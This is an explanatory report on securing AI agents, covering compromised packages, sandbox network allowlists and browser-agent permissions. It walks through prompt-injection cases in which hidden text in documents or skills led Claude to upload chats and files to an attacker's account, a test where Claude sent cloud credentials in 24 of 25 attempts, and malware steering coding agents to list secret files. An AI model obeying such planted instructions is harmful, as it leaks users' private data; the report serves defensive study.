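Palo Alto Networks' *AI Skill Security Rules* describes seven automated checks for similar problems, which an operator could use as a reminder of what to look for. Each check can block a skill or only record a warning. Blocking makes sense for stolen credentials and hidden behaviour. The choice is harder for outgoing data, because many legitimate skills have to send data. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the machine were slightly more common among clean skills than suspicious ones.

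This review is often short, because half of the clean skills on ClawHub have instructions under about 4,000 characters, or roughly two pages. Reading them would also expose the most common attack, a fake prerequisite, which 86% of Guo and colleagues' 703 real malicious skills relied on. A backdoor deep in working code is much harder to spot, so an operator who can't read the scripts should choose a skill without scripts or ask someone who can read them.

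### Whether the registry or the operator should review

The registry can do some of this far more efficiently than an operator can. It can detect that one account has uploaded hundreds of near-identical skills, which an operator can't do by examining one of them. Removing a skill also protects everyone who hasn't yet installed it. Many of OpenClaw's users would not know what to look for in a script. Koi concluded that manual review could not keep up once a registry had more than 2,000 skills, and ClawHub now has over thirty times as many.

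Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that registries hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has checked it. That would have meant about 530 reviews in February, which seems manageable. Checking all 25,504 suspicious skills by hand in May would have been much harder. Holzbauer and colleagues' automated comparison costs about one cent per skill, or roughly $250 for all of them, but ClawHub would first have to get publishers to link their source projects.

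Registry scanning, however good, does not show what each agent has access to. A skill that uploads drafts to an honest translation company may be fine for a travel blog but unacceptable for a clinic. Only the operator can judge whether a skill is suitable, and OpenClaw's maintainers already expect operators to treat every plugin they install as trusted code.

The registry should be responsible for stopping malware, impersonation and mass uploads, and the operator for deciding whether a skill's access fits the job. OpenClaw currently treats ClawHub as a trusted source, which makes it easy for operators to skip that decision. A company can follow Snyk's advice to keep a private registry of approved skills, and let its agents install only from there. One careful review then covers every agent in the company. People who run OpenClaw at home have no colleague to review skills for them, so they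 have more reason to install few skills and to keep valuable accounts off the machine.

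## Compromised updates and packages that agents install themselves

An operator's review of a package covers only the version the reviewer read. The author can publish a different version the next day, and so can anyone who steals the author's publishing credentials. Many installers fetch the newest version unless the operator configures them not to. Between August 2025 and March 2026, three packages became malicious in this way, and reading their earlier versions would not have revealed the malicious code. Agents also sometimes choose and install packages that nobody has reviewed.

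### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool that programmers use to build and test large projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Nx has about 6 million installs a week from npm, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, an account of the attack by the company behind Nx.

OSV's *MAL-2025-41443* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces Nx's advisory with a timeline to the minute. The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 pm US Eastern time. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 pm, but nobody on the Nx team noticed until 9:58 pm. npm removed the main packages at 10:44 pm, four hours and 12 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. Two related packages stayed up until the next morning.

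The malware ran from an install script, a program that npm runs automatically while installing a package. It searched the computer for credentials and posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to get AI coding tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to list text and settings files, which often contain secrets. An ordinary search program could have made the same list, but the AI tools might already have had permission to search the files.

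Some victims had never chosen to use Nx. Nx's own add-on for the VS Code editor installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to install it. The advisory mentions AI agents as another way a package can be installed without anyone asking for it.

SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* reports that the attack compromised more than 2,000 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories. Much of the damage came after npm removed the packages. On 28 and 29 August, the attackers used stolen tokens to enter 480 accounts and make about 6,700 private repositories public. Roughly 300 of those accounts belonged to organisations, according to SecurityWeek. A token with a 15-minute lifetime, stolen on the first evening, would have expired before 28 August.

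A reviewer who read the previous version, 21.4.1, would have found nothing wrong with it. The weakness was in an automated check that Nx's team ran on proposed code changes, which few people reviewing a package would examine. The team added the check on 21 August and removed it the next day after someone pointed out the flaw in public. But older branches of the project still contained it, and the attackers used one of those branches to steal the publishing token on 24 August.

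The malicious versions lacked provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. From this, the Nx team could tell that the releases had not come from its own publishing system. But npm installs packages without provenance, so the missing record did not stop users from installing the malicious versions. Nx's tools now check for provenance before running the latest version.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

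Postmark sends email for other companies' programs. Its official MCP server on GitHub lets agents send mail through the service. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that another developer published an npm package with the same name, postmark-mcp. The security firm Koi found that the developer had copied the official code and that 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email the package sent.

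The agent sent the server a request to send a message, and the server reported success, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. An employee who approved each email would probably have missed the extra recipient too, because the server added it after receiving the agent's request.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations but did not remove existing copies. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared on 26 September, so users were probably exposed for about nine days before they could easily have learned of the problem.

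Nobody knows how many people had email stolen. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and guessed that 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through the package. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of only 1,643 downloads. Koi also says the package had become part of developers' daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates its first upload to 15 September. If that date is right, all 15 harmless versions came out within about two days, and few people can have relied on the package for long.

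Someone who read version 1.0.15 would have found working code that stole nothing. But checking who published the package, as one would for a new skill, should have raised doubts, because the npm package did not belong to Postmark.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to models from many companies. It is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised and that the project used in its release process.

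The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and server login keys. One version ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine was using LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the malware after an MCP plugin in the coding agent Cursor installed LiteLLM as a dependency, a package that another package needs. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed. Without that bug, the theft could easily have gone on longer.

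Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since it runs the registry and published them over a week later. Many downloads come from automated systems that rebuild the same software repeatedly, so neither download total is a count of victims.

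PyPI estimated from the download rate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were taking whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found that 88% of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions and was unaffected.

The maintainers later checked the releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found them clean. Even someone who read the source code on GitHub during the attack would have missed the malicious code, because it was only in the PyPI packages. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out this mismatch. A reviewer therefore has to read the files the installer will download.

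Stolen credentials let attackers move from one project to another. PyPI warns that malware on a developer's machine may find tokens for publishing other packages, and those packages then spread the malware to more developers. In May 2026, a single campaign put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, according to LiteLLM.

### Names that the agent supplies

A coding agent asked to draw a chart may install another library to do it. It may take the library's name from a web page or a project file, or produce it from memory. Models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist, and an attacker who guesses such a name can register it and wait for an agent to install the package. Attackers also register misspellings of popular names. PyPI says that most of the malware it receives comes in new packages, many with lookalike names, and people create 700 to 800 new projects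 there each day.

A record of approved versions does not help with a package the project has never used. Waiting a few days may not help either, since the attacker could have registered the name months ago. It is safer to let the agent suggest a package and install it only if the name is already on an approved list.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for building and running agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs an agent's code in a sandbox. A helper function installs the packages that the code needs, and it placed each package name in a command. Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found that a specially written package name could cause another command to run.

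Some operators had attached an execution role to the sandbox, which lets code there use other AWS services. The command could then read the role's temporary credentials. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the name could come from a user, a list of dependencies in someone else's repository, or other untrusted content that the agent processed. An attacker who could plant text for the agent to read might have been able to supply the name.

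AWS needed two attempts to fix the helper. The helper originally looked for forbidden characters, but its list was incomplete, like OpenClaw's denylist of settings. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that in April AWS began checking whether each name had the right form. Garcia also got past that check, because it was too lenient about an optional part of the name. Since version 1.18.1, released in July, the helper has also marked each name as plain text so that the sandbox cannot run it as a command.

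The commands did not escape the sandbox, but the role's credentials were already inside it. AWS's bulletins on the two flaws, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), describe commands running in the sandbox but do not mention those credentials. An operator who had attached a powerful role and read only the bulletins could have underestimated the danger. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code does not need AWS, and otherwise attaching one with narrow permissions.

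AWS advised operators who could not upgrade not to pass names written by a model to the helper, and its June bulletin recommended a fixed list of approved packages. This advice is sensible, though it makes agents that install their own packages somewhat less convenient.

### How the defences work

An operator who pins a package tells the installer to accept one exact version, such as 1.82.6, instead of "1.80 or later". The operator can also record the file's hash, as with an approved skill, and the installer will refuse a file that does not match.

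A pin covers only the package it names, and most packages depend on others. A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including the dependencies of dependencies. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without hashes is not a proper lockfile. A lockfile also protects a project only if the installer uses it, and Nx's editor add-on fetched the newest version without checking any project's lockfile. An agent with permission to edit a project can usually rewrite its lockfile, so a person should approve changes to that file.

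With a waiting period, the installer ignores any release younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as an example and recommends applying the setting to the whole machine, which could also cover installations that a plugin or agent starts. Waiting could still help if everyone did it, because the discovery of malware does not depend entirely on victims. Koi found the postmark-mcp backdoor by monitoring releases, and researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware. However, the LiteLLM malware came to light when it crashed a victim's computer, so some malware might go unnoticed for longer if nobody installed new releases right away.

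Operators can also turn off install scripts, which would have stopped the Nx malware from running during installation. Some legitimate packages need these scripts to finish setup, so the operator has to allow those scripts individually.

An internal mirror is a company's own store of packages, from which its computers and agents install everything. It helps most if someone approves each version before it enters the store. A mirror that copies new releases automatically can also copy malware, and in its advisory, Nx told companies to delete the malicious versions from their internal registries. The agent's network settings must also block direct access to public registries.

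Before accepting an update, a reviewer can compare it with the approved version and read only what changed. For postmark-mcp, the change was one line. With an MCP server, the reviewer should also compare the list of tools and their descriptions, because the model reads the descriptions as instructions. Software can save a hash of the list and descriptions and block the server if the hash changes. The hash check alone would have missed the postmark-mcp backdoor, which was in the code. If someone else hosts the server, the operator may never see the code and has to rely more on giving the server a narrow credential.

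The table shows whether each defence would have protected an operator who had already approved the last clean version or, for AgentCore, an operator running a flawed version of the helper.

| Defence | Nx | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version with a hash | Yes, except through the editor add-on | Yes | Only if the operator pinned LiteLLM itself | No |
| Lockfile | Yes, except through the editor add-on | Yes | Yes | No |
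| Three-day wait | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| No install scripts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal mirror with approval | Yes, if approval took longer than the attack | Only if the reviewer compared the code | Yes, if approval took longer than the attack | No |
| Fresh review of each update | Probably | Yes, if it covered the code | Probably, if it covered the files on PyPI | No |
| Fixed list of package names | No | No | No | Yes |

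A three-day wait before installing updates would have been ample for Nx and LiteLLM, whose main malicious packages were available for only hours. It would probably have been too short for postmark-mcp, because the public record appeared nine days after the malicious version. A two-week wait might have been enough.

None of these defences helps once the malware has run. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. FutureSearch also advised deleting the installer's saved downloads, which could otherwise reinstall the malicious version. An operator has much less to replace if the agent uses short-lived tokens and the permanent keys are in a vault elsewhere.

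### When a security fix has to wait

Pinning and waiting periods also delay updates that fix security flaws. An operator who had pinned AgentCore's software at version 1.6.0 would have kept its flaw until someone changed the pin. AWS released its first fix in April but did not publish a bulletin until 17 June, so an operator who updated only in response to bulletins would have run the original flawed version about two months longer than necessary. OpenClaw's maintainers took no more than 24 hours to fix the flaw that let web pages guess its password, but a three-day waiting period would have delayed that fix for users.

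PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with software that checks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, widely used tools that propose package updates, skip the wait for security fixes by default. PyPI's installers let an operator override the wait for one exact version.

Operators can reasonably let ordinary updates wait and handle security fixes separately. If an advisory affects a version in use, someone checks that the fix comes from the usual publisher, looks at the changes and installs the fixed version immediately. The advisory should come from a source that the package's publishing account doesn't control. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen publishing token could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, and it would skip the wait.

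The operator should also update on a schedule, because some fixes are released before any advisory, as AWS's did in April. With monthly updates and a three-day wait, the operator would install an unannounced fix at most about five weeks after its release.

How long to wait before installing an update depends partly on what the package does. A program that accepts connections from strangers needs security fixes quickly, because attackers can start using a flaw as soon as they learn of it. A build tool on a programmer's laptop usually has less contact with strangers, but the laptop holds many credentials, so a longer wait makes more sense. People who run an agent at home seldom have time to follow security advisories, so automatic updates with a short wait are probably safer for them than a pinned version they may forget about.

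## Network access in the Claude and Codex sandboxes

Malicious code in a package can copy every credential on a machine, and a planted instruction can lead an agent to collect customers' details, but the attacker gets nothing until the data leaves the machine. Anthropic's Claude products and OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run an agent's code in a sandbox that restricts outbound network access, and the operator decides how strict the restrictions are.

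The usual choices are no network access, an allowlist of permitted domains, or open internet access. An allowlist normally relies on a proxy program that every outgoing connection has to pass through.

### What a proxy can check

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a typical proxy, which runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through this proxy, which checks the hostname of each requested site against the allowlist. It also refuses names that lead only to local addresses, much as OpenClaw's browser blocks private addresses. Programs that can't work through a proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to permitted hosts.

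Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the website, so a proxy that only relays it can read little beyond the domain. To check more, the proxy has to decrypt each request, read it and encrypt it again.

| Part of the request | Proxy that only relays | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as pypi.org | Yes, as stated by the program | Yes |
| Method (fetching or submitting data) | No | Yes |
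| Path (the page or function on the site) | No | Yes |
| Account that receives the data | No | Only if the proxy can tell whose credential the request contains |

Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It accepts the hostname a program gives, so malicious code can sometimes name a permitted site and reach a different one. Docker, whose sandboxes also filter by domain, warns that its filter doesn't inspect content and that agents could leak data through a broad domain such as github.com.

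### The current defaults

Default network access varies widely, even among one company's products. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* covers code that Claude runs during a chat, and Anthropic documents Claude Code's cloud sessions separately. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* covers Codex in the cloud, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also covers Codex on a user's own computer. The copies of these documents used for this table date from May to November 2026.

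| Product | Default network access for the agent's commands |
|---|---|
| Claude chat, Free, Pro and Max plans | Approved domains, mainly for installing packages |
| Claude chat, Team plan | Off or approved domains (the help page gives both) |
| Claude chat, new Enterprise customers | Off |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | No sandbox; once a user turns it on, no domains until someone allows them |
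| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | More than 100 listed domains |
| Codex on the user's computer | Off |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Open during setup, then off |

The list for Claude Code's cloud sessions comes with an option called "Allow package managers", but it covers much more than package registries. It includes every address under amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, where Amazon's and Google's customers can rent storage.

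In Codex's cloud version, a setup script with full internet access first installs what the project needs, and the agent then starts work offline. Codex removes any secrets the operator has configured before the agent starts, so a planted instruction can't get the model to reveal them. A malicious package could still steal them, because its install script would run during setup, when both the secrets and the internet are available. Exact versions and lockfiles are therefore especially important in the setup script.

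An operator who wants the agent online can start from an empty allowlist, a preset of about 70 domains called "Common dependencies", or the whole internet. Another setting allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs use to fetch pages or ask about them, and blocks methods such as POST that submit data. This stops ordinary uploads, but data can still leak through the address of a requested page.

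When Codex runs on a user's own computer, one setting turns the network on and another starts the proxy that enforces the allowlist. It is easy to change only the first by mistake, which gives the agent's commands unrestricted network access. Similarly, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, commands run without a sandbox unless the operator has configured Claude Code to exit instead.

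Turning the network off may also leave other connections open. In Claude chat, MCP integrations can still communicate. In Claude Code on a laptop, the sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in web fetch tool or any local MCP servers. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub and MCP traffic bypasses the allowlist. If the operator stores a secret for a particular service, the session can reach that service whatever the network setting.

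### The route through Anthropic's own address

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined Claude chat's default network setting, then called "Package managers only". Its short list of permitted domains began with api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's services. One of those services stores files for anyone with an Anthropic account.

In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger demonstrated an attack that began when a user asked Claude to summarise a document from an attacker. Hidden instructions in the document made Claude save the user's most recent chat as a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could open it. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. Claude refused several versions of the instructions before Rehberger found one that worked reliably.

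The allowlist permitted this traffic because it restricts which domains the sandbox can reach, but not whose account there receives the data. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and warned in the post that other domains on the list might allow similar leaks.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On 30 October it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data out, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. But a user who had chosen a setting with "only" in its name could reasonably have thought that watching was unnecessary.

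### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that can read and edit a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same route worked in Cowork. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gives Cowork a folder of property documents and a skill downloaded from the internet. Text hidden in the skill makes Cowork upload a loan estimate, which contains financial figures and parts of social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asks for approval.

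The main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a stronger model was not a reliable defence. In a different test, PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records, although that model was known to be more resistant to prompt injection.

Anthropic had told Cowork users to look out for suspicious actions and avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to recognise suspicious actions. It also pointed out that Anthropic was encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, which often hold sensitive files.

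Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it would update Cowork's virtual machine, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). In May, Anthropic explained the fix in *How we contain Claude across products*. Cowork's virtual machine now contains a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's address. The proxy passes on only requests with the token issued for that session, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other program.

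The company had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there. It also said the standard isolation software had worked but its own custom proxy had failed.

The May account covers both Cowork and the chat sandbox, where Rehberger first found the problem, but describes this fix only for Cowork. It leaves unclear whether Anthropic also applied the fix to chat. The help page from the same month still included the general warning about leaks and the advice to watch Claude. Anyone who uses Claude chat with confidential files and doesn't need to install packages would be safer turning network access off.

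OpenAI's preset list, "Common dependencies", may have similar gaps. PromptArmor says the list still allows several ways to get data out of Codex, and that attacks already demonstrated by researchers still work. For example, the list includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, all GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy that keeps the user's real credentials outside the session. The proxy blocks GitHub API requests for any repository the user has not attached to the session, so the session normally could not reach an attacker's repository through the API, even though GitHub's domain is permitted.

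### What each looser setting adds

Suppose the support company lets its agent run code to analyse spreadsheets that customers attach to tickets. The code runs in a sandbox, while a separate tool outside the sandbox reads tickets and saves drafts. One spreadsheet contains a planted instruction to send the customer's earlier tickets to a stranger.

| Network setting | What the agent can newly do | What the operator newly risks |
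|---|---|---|
| Off | Analyse files with programs already installed | Private details in a draft reply, since the help-desk tool still works |
| Package registries | Install a library for an unusual file format | Malicious packages coming in, and data going out to any registry that accepts uploads |
| Registries and chosen domains | Look up a delivery on the courier's website | Every function on each added domain, including any that stores or forwards text |
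| Everything | Read any public page and use any online service | Direct uploads to the attacker's own server, and planted instructions on any page the agent reads |

How much risk the third step adds depends on the domain. A courier's website that accepts only a tracking number is of little use to an attacker. A file-sharing service would be much riskier, because the attacker could open an account there and the proxy would allow traffic to it as part of a permitted domain. Before adding a domain, the operator should check whether strangers can open accounts on it and receive data through them.

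Anthropic's help page recommends starting with the network off, then allowing package managers, and then adding domains as the work requires. This order makes sense, but the support company could skip the second step by installing the spreadsheet libraries in advance. The courier's website could then be the only domain it allows.

If the operator allows access to every domain, an attacker no longer faces even the small obstacle of finding a useful service on the allowlist. The agent can also visit pages that nobody at the company has considered, and any of them may contain instructions.

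### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Both Claude leaks depended on the full lethal trifecta. The stranger's text supplied the instruction, the private data was what the attacker wanted, and the connection delivered it. The support company can try to remove each in turn:

- To remove the private data, it can put only the attached spreadsheet in the sandbox and keep the earlier tickets out of the model's input. An instruction in the spreadsheet could then reveal little beyond what its author already knew.
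- It can't remove the untrusted text from ticket work, but it could for a monthly report that uses only counts and dates from its own database. An agent working on that report could have wider network access.
- To remove the way out, it can turn the network off and have an employee check each draft.

Untrusted text is often the hardest to rule out, because it doesn't always arrive in a file or web page. In a controlled phishing test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the colleague gave it to Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, software that looks for planted text had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files Claude could read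 and the places it could send data would have stopped the attack.

Codex's defaults reduce all three ingredients to some extent. The agent works offline after Codex has removed the configured secrets. On a user's computer, its web search normally returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to show the agent a page written for the attack. OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. If a user gives Codex full access to the computer, web search switches to live pages by default, so that one decision can bring back all three ingredients.

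Turning the network on halfway through a task is risky too, since the model's input may still contain private files and text from untrusted sources. Starting a new session with only the material the online part needs is safer.

Breaking up the combination prevents leaks but not other damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't need to send private data anywhere to do that. Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the independent evaluator METR.

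### Network rules that colleagues can review

Network settings often loosen one exception at a time. A programmer adds a domain to the allowlist to finish a job, and months later nobody remembers why it is there. If the company keeps the rules in a text file with its code, each change has a recorded author and date, and a colleague can review it before it takes effect.

Codex has a test version of such a file. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that list the folders an agent's commands can read or change and the domains they can reach. If the support company used Codex to analyse spreadsheets, its profile might contain these network rules:

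```toml
[permissions.spreadsheets.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.spreadsheets.network.domains]
"tracking.courier.example" = "allow"
```

Changing the last line to `"*" = "allow"` would open access to the whole public internet, and anyone reviewing the proposed change would see this immediately. Rules that deny a domain take priority over rules that allow it. Company administrators can also restrict which profiles employees may select.

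Reviewers need to check that the profile is in force, because Codex normally ignores the profile if any configuration file that Codex loads contains one of the older sandbox settings. Profiles also cover only commands on the local machine, so MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools need separate rules. OpenAI adds that the domain rules don't establish whether a permitted destination is trustworthy. The line for the courier, for example, doesn't show what the courier's website can do with the data it receives.

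Claude Code can also keep its rules in files. However, when a user permits a new domain and chooses not to be asked again, it normally saves the decision in a personal settings file and sets git to ignore that file, so colleagues who review the shared project will not see the exception. An administrator can prevent this by making the company's list the only one that applies. The sandbox then blocks all other domains without prompting the user.

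The agent must not be able to edit the rules that restrict it. Codex's standard profile for editing a project makes its settings folder read-only, and Claude Code's sandbox protects its settings files in a similar way. A downloaded project can also weaken the sandbox, because it can include Claude Code settings that exempt certain commands. Claude Code ignores those settings only if an administrator or the user has made certain sandbox rules mandatory. Otherwise, a person who opens a stranger's project should read its settings first.

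### How much work a closed network prevents

The main objection to restricting network access is that an agent without it is much less useful. Anthropic describes Claude as "most powerful with network access", because it can install packages, get current information and use online services. An agent that researches suppliers or checks today's prices can do almost nothing offline.

Coding agents can do a great deal of ordinary programming offline if the packages they need are installed first. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* notes that agents often perform better with a fuller set of dependencies and checking tools, and Codex can install these during setup before working offline. This is harder in Claude Code's cloud sessions, where choosing no network also makes package installations in the setup script fail. Many common tools are already installed there, but an operator who needs others has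 to permit some network access.

Tests that use an outside service are harder to handle. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer's tests could not reach a service run by the company Alpaca. Another user replied that the test program had to be configured to use the proxy. A third reported that connections failed even with internet access on and a suitable allowlist. Problems like these waste hours, and it is tempting to solve them by allowing all connections.

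The temptation is greater when a program can't work in the sandbox at all. Docker, which many programmers use to run containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so the documentation suggests exempting the Docker commands a project needs. An exempted command runs with the user's full access to files and the network. A sandbox so strict that a programmer has to exempt half a project's commands may protect less than a slightly looser one that every command can use.

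A closed network can also let an agent work with fewer interruptions. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking about each one, because the operating system limits the harm they can do. A user may get more done with an offline agent that works uninterrupted for an hour than with a connected one that keeps stopping for permission.

Willison thought Codex's approach of keeping the network off by default and offering an allowlist was sensible when OpenAI introduced it in 2025, and it still seems right for agents that handle private data. Most tasks can start offline. If one fails because it needs a connection, the operator can allow just the domain it needs, preferably with a test account that holds no real data. Agents that need the open web should work in a separate sandbox without private files. The hardest jobs to secure are those that need both private data and the open web,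 such as a personal assistant that reads someone's mail and books their travel. For these, the operator has to rely partly on approvals and on the permissions of the websites and accounts the agent uses.

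## Site permissions and logged-in accounts in browser agents

An AI assistant that books travel has to use many websites that don't issue tokens to programs. A browser agent uses these sites as a person would, by reading pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. If the user is already logged in, the agent can start immediately. This is much of the reason people want to use browser agents, but it also creates most of the risk.

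### What a logged-in browser gives an agent

When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a cookie, a small piece of data, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with every later request, and the site treats those requests as the account owner's until the session expires. An agent working in that browser can therefore use every logged-in account without seeing a password. The session also usually gives the agent broad access. A token might let an agent only read mail, but a logged-in mail page also lets it send messages, delete them and change the forwarding address.

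Browsers and websites have protections against hostile pages, but these don't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. A browser stops a page on one site from reading a page on another, and many websites check that a submitted form came from their own pages. Both rules still let the user move information between tabs. An agent that has read a planted instruction in one tab can therefore open the mail tab and press Send, and the mail service receives an ordinary request from its own page with the user's login cookie. Two-factor login doesn't prevent this, because the user has already logged in. A bank that requires a new code for each payment is better protected, provided the agent can't read the code in the user's mail.

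OpenClaw's maintainers treat remote control of a browser as operator access. According to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, browser agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection because any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain an instruction, and because a manipulated agent can take so many actions.

### Claude's permissions in Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension called Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers. It now calls the extension Claude in Chrome and includes it in every paid plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that staff had used early versions to manage calendars, schedule meetings, draft email replies and handle expense reports. These tasks normally require a logged-in account.

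Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting", Claude waits for the user's consent. In the older side panel, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it wants to use. Once the user approves, it works within that plan without asking again, except for sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the newer side panel, which runs as a Claude Cowork session, it asks before each action.

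"Automatically approve", the default in the newer panel, replaces most of these prompts with an automatic safety check. If the check blocks an action that looks unsafe, Claude finds another way or asks the user. "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", removes both the prompts and the check.

For each website, users can also allow a single action, always allow actions on that site, or decline. After "always allow", Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorisation, such as giving another app access to the account. Otherwise the permission covers almost anything the account can do there, so it is closer to PocketOS's overpowered token than to a token for one ticket. Users can withdraw the permission in the extension's settings, and company administrators can restrict Claude to an allowlist of sites.

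During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked its Chrome extension from sites offering financial services, adult content and pirated content. The current list of blocked sites in Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* covers adult and pirated content, and Claude asks before it opens a financial site. Even with that prompt, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts.

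Another list covers things Claude must never do, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting messages and carrying out instructions from emails or web content. No program can enforce the last of these as a fixed rule, because it amounts to a ban on falling for prompt injection, and Anthropic's tests measure how often Claude breaks it. An operator therefore can't rely on every item on the list as a hard barrier.

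Anthropic's description of "Skip all approvals" is also inconsistent. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but also that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters sensitive information. It is safer to assume that the permission prompts might not appear.

### What the attack tests measured

Anthropic's first published test, in August 2025, used 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer contained a request to delete emails, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation. The new safeguards stopped that attack. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when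 releasing a browser agent with that rate would be a good idea.

Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude skipped most confirmations. A user who read each confirmation might have stopped some of the attacks. The rates apply only when Claude encounters an attack, so 11.2% is not the chance that an attack succeeds on an ordinary page. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic had designed some of its new safeguards for those attacks, so this result is weak evidence of protection against other kinds.

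Later figures come from different tests. The November 2025 test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The 2026 figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Each percentage in the table is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
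|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Claude, version not given | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Up to 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
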